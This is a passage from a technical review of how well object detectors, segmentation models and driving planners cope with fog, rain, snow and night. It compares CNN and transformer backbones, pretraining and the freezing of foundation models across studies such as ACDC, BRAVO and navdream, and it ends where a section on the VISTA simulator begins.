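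DETR's errors also suggest poor training more than an inability to find objects. In clear weather it found 76% of the cars, the same share as YOLO11m. But only 40% of its car boxes were correct, versus 85% for YOLO11m, and its mAP50 for cars was 0.39, compared with 0.83 for YOLO11m. mAP50 depends on ranking correct boxes above wrong ones, so DETR must often have given wrong boxes high confidence.

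The ranking also depends on how the loss is measured. In absolute points, DETR moves from last place to first. Its average score was 0.09 lower in bad weather than in clear weather, the smallest drop of the five detectors, while YOLO11m had the largest, at 0.17. This does not make DETR robust, because its clear-weather score was only 0.28 and had little room to fall. For a car on the road, the score in bad weather matters more than either measure of loss, and YOLO11m's was the highest of the five and DETR's by far the lowest.

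The labels "transformer" and "CNN" may not describe the comparison correctly either. Mahin and colleagues do not name DETR's backbone. If it was a ResNet, as in the original DETR, the image features came from convolutions. They also do not say whether YOLO11m contains self-attention, so it may not be purely convolutional. They trained each detector only once and so could not estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about attention in the backbone.

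### Twenty-two trucks

The ACDC night images contained 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each class counts equally in mAP50, so the buses and trucks determined half of the night score.

Each YOLO detector found 5 of the 22 trucks, a recall of 23%. With so few trucks, the recall on night-time trucks in general could be very different. One standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

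(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trucks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/22 and n = 22, the result is 0.27 ± 0.17, or about 10% to 43%. Faster R-CNN found 9 of the 22 trucks, which gives an interval of 23% to 61%. The calculation treats the 22 trucks as independent examples. If the same truck appeared in several images, the uncertainty would be greater.

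When buses and trucks are left out and only cars and people are counted, the loss at night falls from 50–63% to 27–39%. Average retention over the four conditions rises to between 0.83 and 0.88. DETR is still last and Faster R-CNN still first, but the gap between them halves from 0.12 to 0.06. Night remains the worst condition for all five detectors, so the small samples affect the size of the measured loss but not the main finding.

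For the rain results, the problem is that Mahin and colleagues do not explain where some of their images came from. They list 1,661 rain images, but Sakaridis and colleagues describe only 1,000 in ACDC.

### Why fog seemed harmless

Fog can affect cameras more than the small average loss suggests, because better results for large vehicles offset the losses for people. All five detectors lost 9% to 13% of their score for people, who are small in the image when far away. The YOLO detectors lost less than 1% for cars, and most detectors did as well or better on buses and trucks than in clear weather. The bus results are based on only 23 buses.

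Fog is unlikely to have made buses easier to see, so other differences between the two datasets probably raised the scores. The clear BDD100K test images contain about 11 cars each and the ACDC fog images about 4, so the cars in ACDC may hide one another less often. Objects that fog hid completely have no labels, which would also raise the scores because missing those objects doesn't count as an error.

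Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found a similar pattern within ACDC. They trained EVA-02, a transformer-based vision foundation model, to detect objects in all of ACDC's conditions. Its average precision, measured over several overlap thresholds, was 53% in fog and 47% in snow but only 32% in clear weather. They call the fog scores unexpectedly high. Unlike Mahin and colleagues, they included fog in the training data, but their results still strongly suggest that objects in ACDC's fog images are easier to detect for reasons unrelated to fog.

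Mahin and colleagues could have separated the effect of weather from that of location by also testing their detectors on ACDC's clear images. Without that test, the reported losses also include the effects of a different camera, country and mix of traffic, which could make the effect of rain, snow and night look larger or smaller than it is.

Fog can be hard to correct in real images. Nguyen and Le tested detectors on RTTS, a collection of real foggy scenes. RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, had an average precision of 41.6%. When they first processed the images with each of five restoration programs, its average precision ranged from 38.4% to 41.7%, so none of the programs helped noticeably and some did harm. A restored image can look better to a person without giving the detector any new information. Restoration also lowered the speed from 54 frames per second to between 1.5 and 25.

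### How much of the loss training can recover

If a model fails in fog only because fog looks unfamiliar, training on foggy images should restore most of its score. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this with HRNet, a CNN that keeps high-resolution features throughout. They trained it on Cityscapes, the clear-weather German street scenes, and separately on ACDC, and measured its performance in mIoU.

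| Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

On clear Cityscapes images, HRNet scored 80.4. Training on ACDC recovered about 86% of the drop from that score in fog and 75% at night. The images still contained enough information for the same network to label them correctly, so missing information did not cause most of the original drop. Some of the recovery probably came from learning ACDC's camera and Swiss streets rather than its weather.

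Training on a few labelled images raised scores considerably. DeepLabv2, an older CNN, scored 38.0 on ACDC when it had seen only Cityscapes and 47.1 after training on 100 labelled ACDC images. Sakaridis and colleagues also tried eight methods that adapt a model to ACDC using unlabelled images, and the best reached 45.7.

Night images seem especially useful for training. DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's night images scored 58.5 in fog and 55.6 in rain, while the version trained only on fog images scored 40.7 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that features learned at night carry over better to the other conditions than features learned in those conditions carry over to night.

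Shapiro and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using a more recent attention-based model. They trained Rein, which adds small trainable parts to a frozen vision foundation model, on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear images. Its training therefore included images from the same camera and region as the bad-weather and night tests. Its mIoU was 78.6 in clear weather, 83.5 in fog, 78.7 in rain and 77.0 in snow, but 57.8 at night.

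Darkness was the only condition that greatly lowered this model's score. Adding ACDC's real bad-weather images to the training data raised the night score only to 62.1, closing about a fifth of the gap to the clear-weather score. Simple alterations to clear training images, such as changes in colour and blur, raised it to 60.6. Combining these alterations with images from a system that used a simulator and image generators gave 60.5.

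Information loss may explain part of the remaining gap at night, but rare classes also affect it. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested DeepLabv3+ on each condition separately, it scored 8.3 on trucks at night and 62 to 69 in the other conditions. The mIoU is an average over 19 classes, so raising the night truck score to the fog score of 69.3 would alone raise the night mIoU by about 3 points. ACDC has few trucks at night, and a network cannot learn a class well from a handful of examples, even if they are clearly visible.

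### Comparisons of segmentation backbones

Results on clear images did not predict how the older segmentation models would do in bad weather. Of the five CNN-based models that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, RefineNet did best on ACDC with 43.7. HRNet scored only 35.3, although it was the best of the four models they later trained on ACDC. DANet came last with 33.1, so applying attention to the features from a convolutional backbone did not guarantee robustness.

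de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, compared these older designs with newer ones. They trained the models on Cityscapes, gave each its own recommended training, and tested them on ACDC. The table also shows the expected calibration error (ECE), for which 0 is perfect. The first four models had their backbones pretrained on ImageNet alone or on the larger ImageNet-21k, as marked.

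| Model | Type of backbone | Cityscapes mIoU | ACDC mIoU | Retention | Cityscapes ECE | ACDC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50, ImageNet | Older CNN | 76.4 | 47.5 | 62% | 0.007 | 0.195 |
| BiT ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | Older CNN | 76.5 | 46.7 | 61% | 0.007 | 0.196 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | Modern CNN | 80.4 | 58.8 | 73% | 0.008 | 0.190 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | Modern CNN | 81.6 | 60.6 | 74% | 0.008 | 0.201 |
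| SegFormer-B5 | Transformer | 80.9 | 59.4 | 73% | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| Segmenter | ViT | 76.2 | 63.2 | 83% | 0.008 | 0.186 |

The newer models were clearly more robust than the ResNet, whether or not they used attention. ConvNeXt-B and SegFormer-B5 were nearly equal, as in the comparisons on ordinary photographs. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet raised ConvNeXt-B's ACDC score by 1.8 points and slightly lowered the ResNet's. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 11 to 14 points between ConvNeXt-B and the ResNet, but these tests cover only two sizes of ImageNet and no foundation models.

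The best result for attention in this group came from Segmenter, which had the highest ACDC score in the table even though it was no better than the ResNet on Cityscapes. But it uses the large ViT, which has more than three times as many weights as ConvNeXt-B. De Jorge and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-L, which is closer in size to the large ViT, and concluded that no family of models was significantly better on all the datasets. Training length also mattered, as SegFormer-B5 scored 57.0 on ACDC after 80,000 training steps and 59.4 after 160,000.

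The study also included IDD, a set of street scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. ConvNeXt-B's mIoU fell from 80.4 on Cityscapes to 64.1 on IDD, so an unfamiliar place can lower the score by 16 points. The drop was 22 points on ACDC, where the weather and light had changed too. A drop between datasets therefore should not be attributed to weather alone. Subtracting one drop from the other would not isolate the effect of weather and light, however, because the Swiss streets in ACDC look more like the German streets in Cityscapes than the Indian streets in IDD do.

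In *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies*, Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023) examined which part of the transformer model made it robust. They trained networks on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested them on real Cityscapes scenes. SegFormer reached an mIoU of 45.6, while four CNN-based models scored between 30.9 and 34.3. They then swapped the backbones and heads of SegFormer and DeepLabv3+.

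| Backbone | SegFormer head | DeepLabv3+ head |
|---|---|---|
| MiT-B5, a transformer | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-101, a CNN | 31.9 | 31.0 |

Changing the backbone made a difference of about 14 points, and changing the head less than 1. Pretraining data cannot explain the backbone gap, because all the backbones were pretrained on the same ImageNet collection. Size explains only some of it, since MiT-B3, a smaller version of the transformer, still scored 42.2. But Hoyer and colleagues compared transformers only with ResNet and a close relative, not with a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt, so their experiment doesn't show that attention is the reason for the gap.

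Warm-up, which means starting training with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually, mattered nearly as much as the backbone. Hoyer and colleagues argue that it protects the features from pretraining during the first training steps. Without warm-up, SegFormer scored 35.5, barely more than the older DeepLabv2 scored with it (34.3). Using warm-up for only one of the two models could therefore hide or double the difference between them.

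Hoyer and colleagues also tested their game-trained models on ACDC. With simple colour changes to the training images, ResNet-101 scored 24.2 and the transformer MiT-B5 scored 35.2. With a more advanced way of varying image style, they scored 29.1 and 36.3, so better training reduced the transformer's lead from 11 points to 7. The best complete system, HRDA, which combines a wide, low-resolution view of the scene with a smaller, detailed one, scored 44.0. These scores are low partly because the models had to cope with the change from game graphics to photographs as well as with bad weather.

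Other studies report better results for transformers on real images. *Exploring Consistency in Cross-Domain Transformer for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found that a transformer trained only on clear Cityscapes images outperformed a CNN-based model on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that transformer backbones generalised significantly better than CNNs, but it counts the convolutional InternImage as a transformer. Together, the segmentation studies support an advantage for newer backbones over ResNets, but the only direct comparison with a modern CNN, by de Jorge and colleagues, found no general advantage for attention.

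### Confidence in real weather

The newer segmentation models were more accurate in bad weather, but their confidence scores were no more reliable. In the study by de Jorge and colleagues, every model in the table had a calibration error of at most 0.02 on Cityscapes and about 0.2 on ACDC. Stated confidence on ACDC was therefore off by about 20 percentage points on average, with little difference between CNNs and transformers.

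A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores for "road" and "pavement" are 4 and 2, softmax gives "road" a probability of 88%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%, but the predicted class stays the same. De Jorge and colleagues set the temperature using clear Cityscapes images and found that scaling helped on Cityscapes but made little difference on ACDC.

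Local temperature scaling worked better. It uses a small extra network to choose a temperature for each pixel, based on the image and the original scores. Even when de Jorge and colleagues trained this network only on Cityscapes, it considerably lowered the calibration error on ACDC. For some models it did better than a single temperature chosen with the help of ACDC images.

Besides calibration, confidence can be judged by how well it separates a model's correct predictions from its errors. The ResNet models did this better on clear images, but the newer models did it better on ACDC. A small ResNet-18 was the best at showing lower average confidence on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, a drop that a car could use as a warning that conditions had changed. The model that labels foggy scenes best may therefore not be the best at detecting fog.

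Mahin and colleagues found that calibration error varied widely between their detectors. The YOLO models' error stayed at or below 0.021 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to between 0.24 and 0.28 in ACDC's conditions, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.58. The calculation covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so a detector can have a low error and still miss many pedestrians. At night, for example, YOLO11m had an error of 0.014 but found only 36% of the people.

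Many low-confidence boxes can also make a detector look well calibrated. Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are right, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, although it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the boxes most likely to affect the car's driving. Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest confidence at which they counted a box, so it is unclear how much this affected the comparison.

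### Roads under water and snow

Yang and colleagues describe ACDC's rain as mostly light in the text of their study but list it as heavy in their table of datasets. Their own Singapore dataset, ERF, covers much more extreme conditions, with 100 labelled frames from four videos recorded in rainfall of 57 to 76 mm per hour.

Yang and colleagues then tested models trained on clear Cityscapes images, including a version of HRDA that had also trained on unlabelled ERF frames. The table gives the overlap score for four classes and the mIoU over all 18 classes in the dataset.

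| Model | Road | Pavement | Person | Car | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen backbone | 93.4 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 88.8 | 59.8 |
| Rein | 93.3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 89.9 | 62.4 |
| HRDA, clear images only | 88.7 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 72.4 | 47.6 |
| HRDA, with unlabelled rain images | 70.8 | 33.5 | 45.6 | 70.4 | 50.0 |

Even in violent rain, the best models labelled most of the road and the cars correctly, but they did much worse on pavements and people. Yang and colleagues conclude that none of the models could cope with such rain. In one of their examples, flowing water on the windscreen blurred a car, which DINOv2 labelled as a fence, HRDA as a wall and Rein as road. Rein's error is the most dangerous, since a planner might treat the space as free.

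Training on unlabelled rain images improved HRDA's average but made it much worse at recognising the road. During this training, a model learns partly from its own predictions on the new images, so it can reinforce its mistakes. Hoyer and colleagues' results on ACDC show a similar pattern for DAFormer, an earlier version of their system. After such training, DAFormer had a higher mIoU than the older methods they compared it with, but it scored only 58.4 for road, while one of those methods scored 84.3.

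The ERF results are less certain than the number of frames suggests. The labelled frames come from only four drives. Yang and colleagues labelled every 21st frame of video shot at 15 frames per second, so neighbouring labelled frames can be just 1.4 seconds apart and show almost the same scene. Nobody can calculate how much the rain itself lowered the scores, because there is no clear-weather score for the same streets. The image-based comparison also does not match transformers against CNNs, so it provides little evidence about architecture.

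ACDC gives the clearest class-level results for snow. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested DeepLabv3+ on snowy images, it scored 91.9 for road, slightly below the 92.8 to 94.7 it reached in the other conditions. Snow lowered its pavement score more. Models without such training did much worse. Over all four ACDC conditions, RefineNet scored 66.3 for road and 28.9 for pavement when trained on Cityscapes, and 92.5 and 71.2 when trained on ACDC. Much of the confusion between road and pavement therefore came from unfamiliar appearance, which training could correct.

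In both ACDC and ERF, annotators label lane markings as part of the road, so a model can score over 90 for road without detecting a single line. The high road scores in snow and violent rain show that a model can roughly tell where the road is, but not whether it can find the edges of its lane.

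## Experiments that vary the pretraining

Newer segmentation backbones, with or without attention, beat ResNets in real bad weather, and a large ViT scored best. The studies described so far mostly varied pretraining between two sizes of ImageNet. Vision foundation models learn from far more images. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million, and its successor, introduced in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), on about 1.7 billion. Nearly all of these models are ViTs, so replacing a ResNet with one changes both the architecture and the pretraining.

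Researchers have often separated the effects of architecture and pretraining by keeping one architecture and changing its pretraining. Giving a CNN and a ViT the same strong pretraining would test attention more directly, but researchers have seldom done this.

The foundation models also differ in their pretraining task. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels, largely by producing matching features for different crops of the same image. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. EVA-02 learns to predict a CLIP model's features for hidden parts of an image.

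### Real scenes redrawn in ten styles

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, changed how driving scenes look while trying to keep the road, the traffic and the right path the same, so a lower score should reflect only the change in appearance. They took 2,304 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, each with three camera views, and used Flux, an image generator that follows written instructions, to redraw them in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, an old photograph and computer-game graphics. The benchmark, navdream, contains 69,120 images.

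The team tested three planners. LTF predicts a single path directly. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy versions of 20 typical paths and refines them step by step. GTRS-Dense rates a large, fixed set of candidate paths and picks the highest-rated one. All three originally had convolutional backbones, ResNet-34 for the first two and VoVNet for GTRS-Dense.

The score, called EPDMS, runs from 0 to 100 and has the form

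score = 100 × (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the quality terms).

The penalty terms cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The quality terms include progress, lane keeping and comfort. A path with a quality average of 0.9 scores 90 if every penalty term is 1, but 0 if leaving the drivable area makes that term 0.

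Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of each planner. The first had the original backbone and ordinary training. The second had the same backbone but also trained on scenes in five of the ten styles. The third replaced the backbone with a frozen DINOv3 ViT and trained only on ordinary images. The final tests used held-out scenes in the other five styles. The table gives the scores on the original and restyled images, and the percentage lost.

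| Planner | Original backbone | With style augmentation | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (0.7%) |

The original planners failed in different ways. The share of LTF's paths that stayed within the drivable area fell from 92.4% to 87.5%. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road but made less progress, and in one example it planned almost no movement.

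Frozen DINOv3 nearly eliminated the loss for all three planners, but the cause is unclear from this comparison because the new backbone differs from ResNet-34 in several ways. It uses attention, has 840 million weights instead of about 22 million, had far more pretraining, and stayed frozen. Style augmentation alone, without any attention in the backbone, closed between a quarter and two thirds of the CNNs' gap to DINOv3 on the restyled images.

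### The same ViT, frozen and fine-tuned

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also compared two training methods on the same architecture. They gave LTF a smaller DINOv3 ViT, with 86 million weights, and trained it once with this backbone frozen and once with it fine-tuned. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled images, the frozen version scored 84.5, a loss of 2.2%, and the fine-tuned version scored 79.9, a loss of 7.5%.

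Leaving the DINOv3 weights unchanged protected the planner from the change in image style. Attention and strong pretraining were not enough without this. The fine-tuned ViT started from the same weights as the frozen one, but its score fell nearly as much as the ResNet-34's and was 2 points lower on the restyled images than that of the ResNet-34 with style augmentation. Fine-tuning presumably fitted the features to the look of the training images, at the expense of more general features that DINOv3 had already learned.

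The size of the benefit may depend on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list one learning rate for LTF with DINOv3, 0.0003, and no separate rate for the fine-tuned backbone. Other teams use much lower rates for pretrained backbones, such as 0.00001 in the *Rein++* study described below. If the ViT was trained at 0.0003, it may have lost more of its general features than necessary.

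When the backbone is frozen, the layers after it must also do more to adapt its general features to driving. Wang, Zhou and colleagues inserted an adapter between DINOv3 and the planner for this purpose. With a simple two-layer adapter, LTF scored 81.4 on the standard NAVSIM test, below the original planner's 84.7. It scored 86.6 with an adapter that had four layers and a small convolutional network, so even the "DINOv3" planners contain some convolution.

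The experiment did not include a frozen CNN with equally good pretraining, so it shows that freezing a well-pretrained ViT works, but not that the backbone has to be a ViT.

### Limits of the restyled scenes

The ten styles include neither night nor fog, although night caused the largest losses in the ACDC tests. The closest substitutes are sunset and digital noise, which imitates a camera working in low light. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report only an average over the five test styles, so readers cannot separate a planner's result in heavy snow from its results in other styles, such as old photographs.

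The benchmark also tests changes in appearance, not loss of information, because every car and kerb must remain in the picture after restyling. The instructions for heavy snow asked for reduced visibility, so Flux may have hidden some distant objects, but the team did not measure how well small objects remained visible. A frozen backbone that copes with streets restyled to look snowy may do no better than any other backbone when snow hides a pedestrian.

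DINOv3 may also have had an advantage because its 1.7 billion pretraining images probably included many sunsets, snowy streets and old photographs. The restyled scenes differed from the planner's driving data, but the backbone may have learned from similar images. This is a benefit of broad pretraining, but it is different from coping with something entirely new.

Finally, the tests are open loop, and the planners can also use the car's own speed, which restyling does not change. A 10% loss in the planning score could therefore accompany a larger loss in perception.

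### The BRAVO challenge

An earlier competition had shown how much pretraining matters in segmentation. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly 100 submissions in two tracks. In the first, teams could train only on Cityscapes. The organisers tested the models on ACDC, on real photographs of unusual objects in the road, and on Cityscapes images with synthetic raindrops, lens flare, inserted objects or altered backgrounds. They ranked the models on a combination of accuracy, the reliability of the models' confidence and the ability to flag unfamiliar objects.

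*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winning model, which was built by attaching a single simple layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuning the whole model. This model scored 77.9 out of 100, compared with 47.1 for SegFormer-B5. The paper also tests the effect of changing the ViT's size or pretraining. The table gives the average mIoU over all the test sets except the real photographs of unusual objects. The last two rows are other models in the competition.

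| Backbone | Pretraining | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, about 21 million weights | ImageNet | 44.9 |
| ViT-S | DINOv2 | 66.5 |
| ViT-B, 86 million | DINOv2 | 71.7 |
| ViT-L, 300 million | DINOv2 | 75.9 |
| ViT-g, 1.1 billion | DINOv2 | 77.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | ImageNet | 67.4 |
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 65.3 |

Better pretraining raised the small ViT's score by 21.6 points. Making the DINOv2 model about 50 times larger added only another 11.1. With ordinary ImageNet pretraining, the small ViT scored 20 points below a model built on a ResNet-101, so attention did not make up for weak pretraining. However, the ResNet-101 is about twice as large, and the training settings may have suited DINOv2 better than the ImageNet ViT. Kerssies and colleagues give no scores on clear Cityscapes images, so some of the 21.6 points may reflect better segmentation in general rather than greater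 robustness.

The winning model shows that fine-tuning can preserve the benefit of pretraining. Kerssies and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the overall learning rate because this gave better results. They did not test a frozen backbone.

Pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration. The expected calibration error was 0.017 for both the ImageNet ViT-S and the DINOv2 ViT-L, but 0.307 for SegFormer-B5. Kerssies and colleagues used no special calibration method and could not explain the low errors. The choice of head affected calibration more. With ViT-g, a more complex head, Mask2Former, raised the mIoU slightly, from 77.6 to 78.2, but increased the calibration error from 0.018 to 0.050.

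In the second track, teams could also train on other driving datasets, but to the organisers' surprise, this did not improve the results. The winner used InternImage, the large pretrained model based on deformable convolution, and scored 62.6. Vu and colleagues conclude that a robust, heavily pretrained backbone matters more than a sophisticated design for the later stages. Comparing the two tracks' winners is not a fair test of convolution against attention, because their training data, pretraining and methods for flagging unfamiliar objects all differed.

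BRAVO's accuracy scores, like navdream's, mainly measure how well models handle changes in appearance. The organisers excluded pixels where the image showed too little to judge what was there, such as those behind the brightest part of a flare.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models in real bad weather

*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared several foundation models on real weather. Each was trained on Cityscapes with the same type of head and tested on ACDC. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights, froze the backbone, or used an improved version of Rein, which keeps the backbone frozen but trains a small set of vectors at each layer. The layer compares every patch with these vectors, much as attention compares patches with one another, and uses the result to correct the patch's features. For a ViT-L, this means training 3 million weights instead of 304 million. The table gives mIoU.

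| Backbone | All weights fine-tuned | Frozen | Frozen, with Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 63.2 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| EVA-02, ViT-L | 69.4 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 69.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Radio, ViT-g | 70.9 | 64.1 | 72.2 |

The first three rows are close to a direct test of pretraining, because the models are all ViTs of about the same size. Their scores differ by 15.5 points when the models are frozen and by 6.2 when they are fine-tuned. By comparison, in the study by de Jorge and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B and SegFormer-B5, a modern CNN and a transformer with ordinary pretraining, scored about 1 point apart on ACDC.

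Freezing helped DINOv2 but harmed the others. A likely reason is that DINOv2's features describe each part of an image in detail, whereas CLIP learned mainly to match whole images with captions. Freezing also worsened CLIP's results in the RoboBEV tests of models that build a bird's-eye view.

Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage of training fewer weights to reduced overfitting. In tests with video-game images as training data, full fine-tuning gave the lowest training error, but Rein gave the best results on real streets. The effect varied by class. Freezing DINOv2 instead of fine-tuning it improved its labelling of pavements (62.8 against 57.4) but made its labelling of trains much worse (35.0 against 61.3).

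Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for DINOv2 in *FisherTune*. Their DINOv2 ViT-L, also trained on Cityscapes, scored 71.7 on ACDC when fully fine-tuned and 67.5 when frozen. They also tested it on several other real-image datasets.

| Test images | All weights fine-tuned | Frozen | Rein | FisherTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Zurich | 50.4 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| Foggy Driving | 55.3 | 43.7 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
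| Dark Zurich | 62.7 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Nighttime Driving | 47.7 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| ACDC, rain | 75.2 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| ACDC, snow | 76.8 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

FisherTune, the method they propose, updates only about 5% of the backbone's weights. To choose them, it estimates how strongly each weight affects the training error L. This quantity, the Fisher information F, is the average of (∂L/∂θ)² for a weight θ. The method then randomly alters the average and spread of the image features to imitate new conditions, and calculates a second value, F′. The relative change is

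ΔF = |F − F′| / min(F, F′).

FisherTune favours weights with high F and high ΔF. A weight whose F rises from 2 to 6 has a ΔF of 2, while one whose F rises from 5 to 5.5 has a ΔF of 0.1. On ACDC, the choice of weights mattered more than the number updated. Updating a random 5% gave an mIoU of 71.0, while choosing by F alone gave 71.4, by ΔF alone 76.1, and by both 77.5.

Part of the comparison with Rein is uncertain because Zhao, Li and colleagues may have copied its ACDC figures instead of training Rein themselves under the same settings as the other methods. The figures they give (77.6 overall, 78.2 in rain and 79.5 in snow) exactly match the test results in *Rein++*.

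It is unclear why the two studies reached different results when freezing DINOv2. Both used ViT-L, trained on Cityscapes and attached a similar kind of head. Differences in learning rate, image size or the choice of ACDC test images could explain the disagreement. Freezing alone is therefore not a reliable remedy, even for the same backbone. Rein, which makes only limited changes, was more dependable, and with DINOv2 it beat both freezing and full fine-tuning in both studies.

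Strong pretraining does not help equally with every kind of degradation. In *Rein++*, the adapted model scored 70.6 on ACDC's night images, compared with 52.7 for HGFormer, an earlier transformer system. But on Cityscapes images with the most severe Gaussian noise, the adapted model scored only 6.2, compared with HGFormer's 27.2. Averaged over all 16 severe corruptions, the two scored almost the same, at 60.0 and 59.4. Noise that strong is far from typical of a night photograph, but the result is evidence against relying on attention's smoothing to remove noise.

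### A CNN and a ViT with the same teacher

The DINOv3 family allows a closer comparison of architectures. Siméoni and colleagues trained a ViT with 6.7 billion weights, then trained smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts to reproduce its features.

The table compares them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. ADE20k tests segmentation of ordinary scenes and is scored in mIoU. The first row is a ConvNeXt trained on labelled images from the larger version of ImageNet. Its classification scores are for smaller input images, on which it did better than on larger ones.

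| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary pretraining | 89.3 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 26.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, DINOv3 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ViT-B, DINOv3 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DINOv3 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 |
| ViT-L, DINOv3 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

The three smaller models have 86 to 89 million weights and are equally accurate on ImageNet, so their results under distribution shift are easy to compare. DINOv3 pretraining raised the ConvNeXt's accuracy by 20.9 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 7.7 on ObjectNet. The ViT trained with the same teacher was 1.5 points less accurate than the DINOv3 ConvNeXt on ImageNet-R and 2.8 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Pretraining made a much larger difference than architecture on both tests.

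The ViT was clearly better at segmentation, leading by 5.5 points, possibly in part because its features form a finer grid than those in the last layer of a ConvNeXt. The larger ViT also beat the larger ConvNeXt on everything, but it has 300 million weights against 198 million and needs nearly five times as much computation. The smaller ViT needs 2.7 times as much computation as its ConvNeXt counterpart. The teacher was also a ViT, which may have made its features easier for other ViTs to reproduce.

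None of these tests involves fog, rain or night driving, and no published study appears to have compared CNN and ViT students on such images. Using a frozen DINOv3 ConvNeXt in the planners from *The Constant Eye* would show whether a CNN handles restyled images as well as a ViT with the same teacher.

*See Less, Drive Better* (2026) reports that convolutional and transformer driving policies performed similarly when neither used foundation-model features. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that policies using such features were far more robust in the VISTA simulator.

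*LUMA* (July 2026), a broader comparison, tested many segmentation backbones with one training method and also found that the best ViTs, hybrids and models without attention generally scored close to one another. When only the pretraining changed, the pretraining task mattered more than ImageNet accuracy, and DINOv3 did best on Cityscapes, with DINOv2 close behind. These scores show that a modern CNN can compete with a ViT at segmenting ordinary images, but not that its accuracy would drop as little in bad weather.

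## Driving policies tested in simulation

Most of the pretraining experiments scored the labels a model gave to still images or the paths it proposed for recorded drives. A driving policy is a model that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. Letting it control a car in a simulator can show whether small errors add up.

Tests on recorded drives can rank policies wrongly. In *VISTA 2.0*, Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a small CNN to steer. One learned only from recordings of human drivers. The other learned in a simulator from a controller that knew the car's exact position and demonstrated how to return to the centre of the lane. On recorded daytime drives, the version that copied humans had about a fifth of the other's steering error. In closed loop, however, its crash rate was 8.0%, compared with 0.2% for the other. A crash meant straying more than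 2 m from the human driver's path.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, found a similar mismatch when they compared two planners, VAD and UniAD. VAD's paths were closer to the recorded ones, with an average error of 0.89 m against UniAD's 1.08 m, but UniAD succeeded in 47% of the closed-loop drives and VAD in 35%.

A simulator can also change one condition while keeping the others fixed, although how well this works depends on how it produces its images.

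### Five factors in the VISTA simulator

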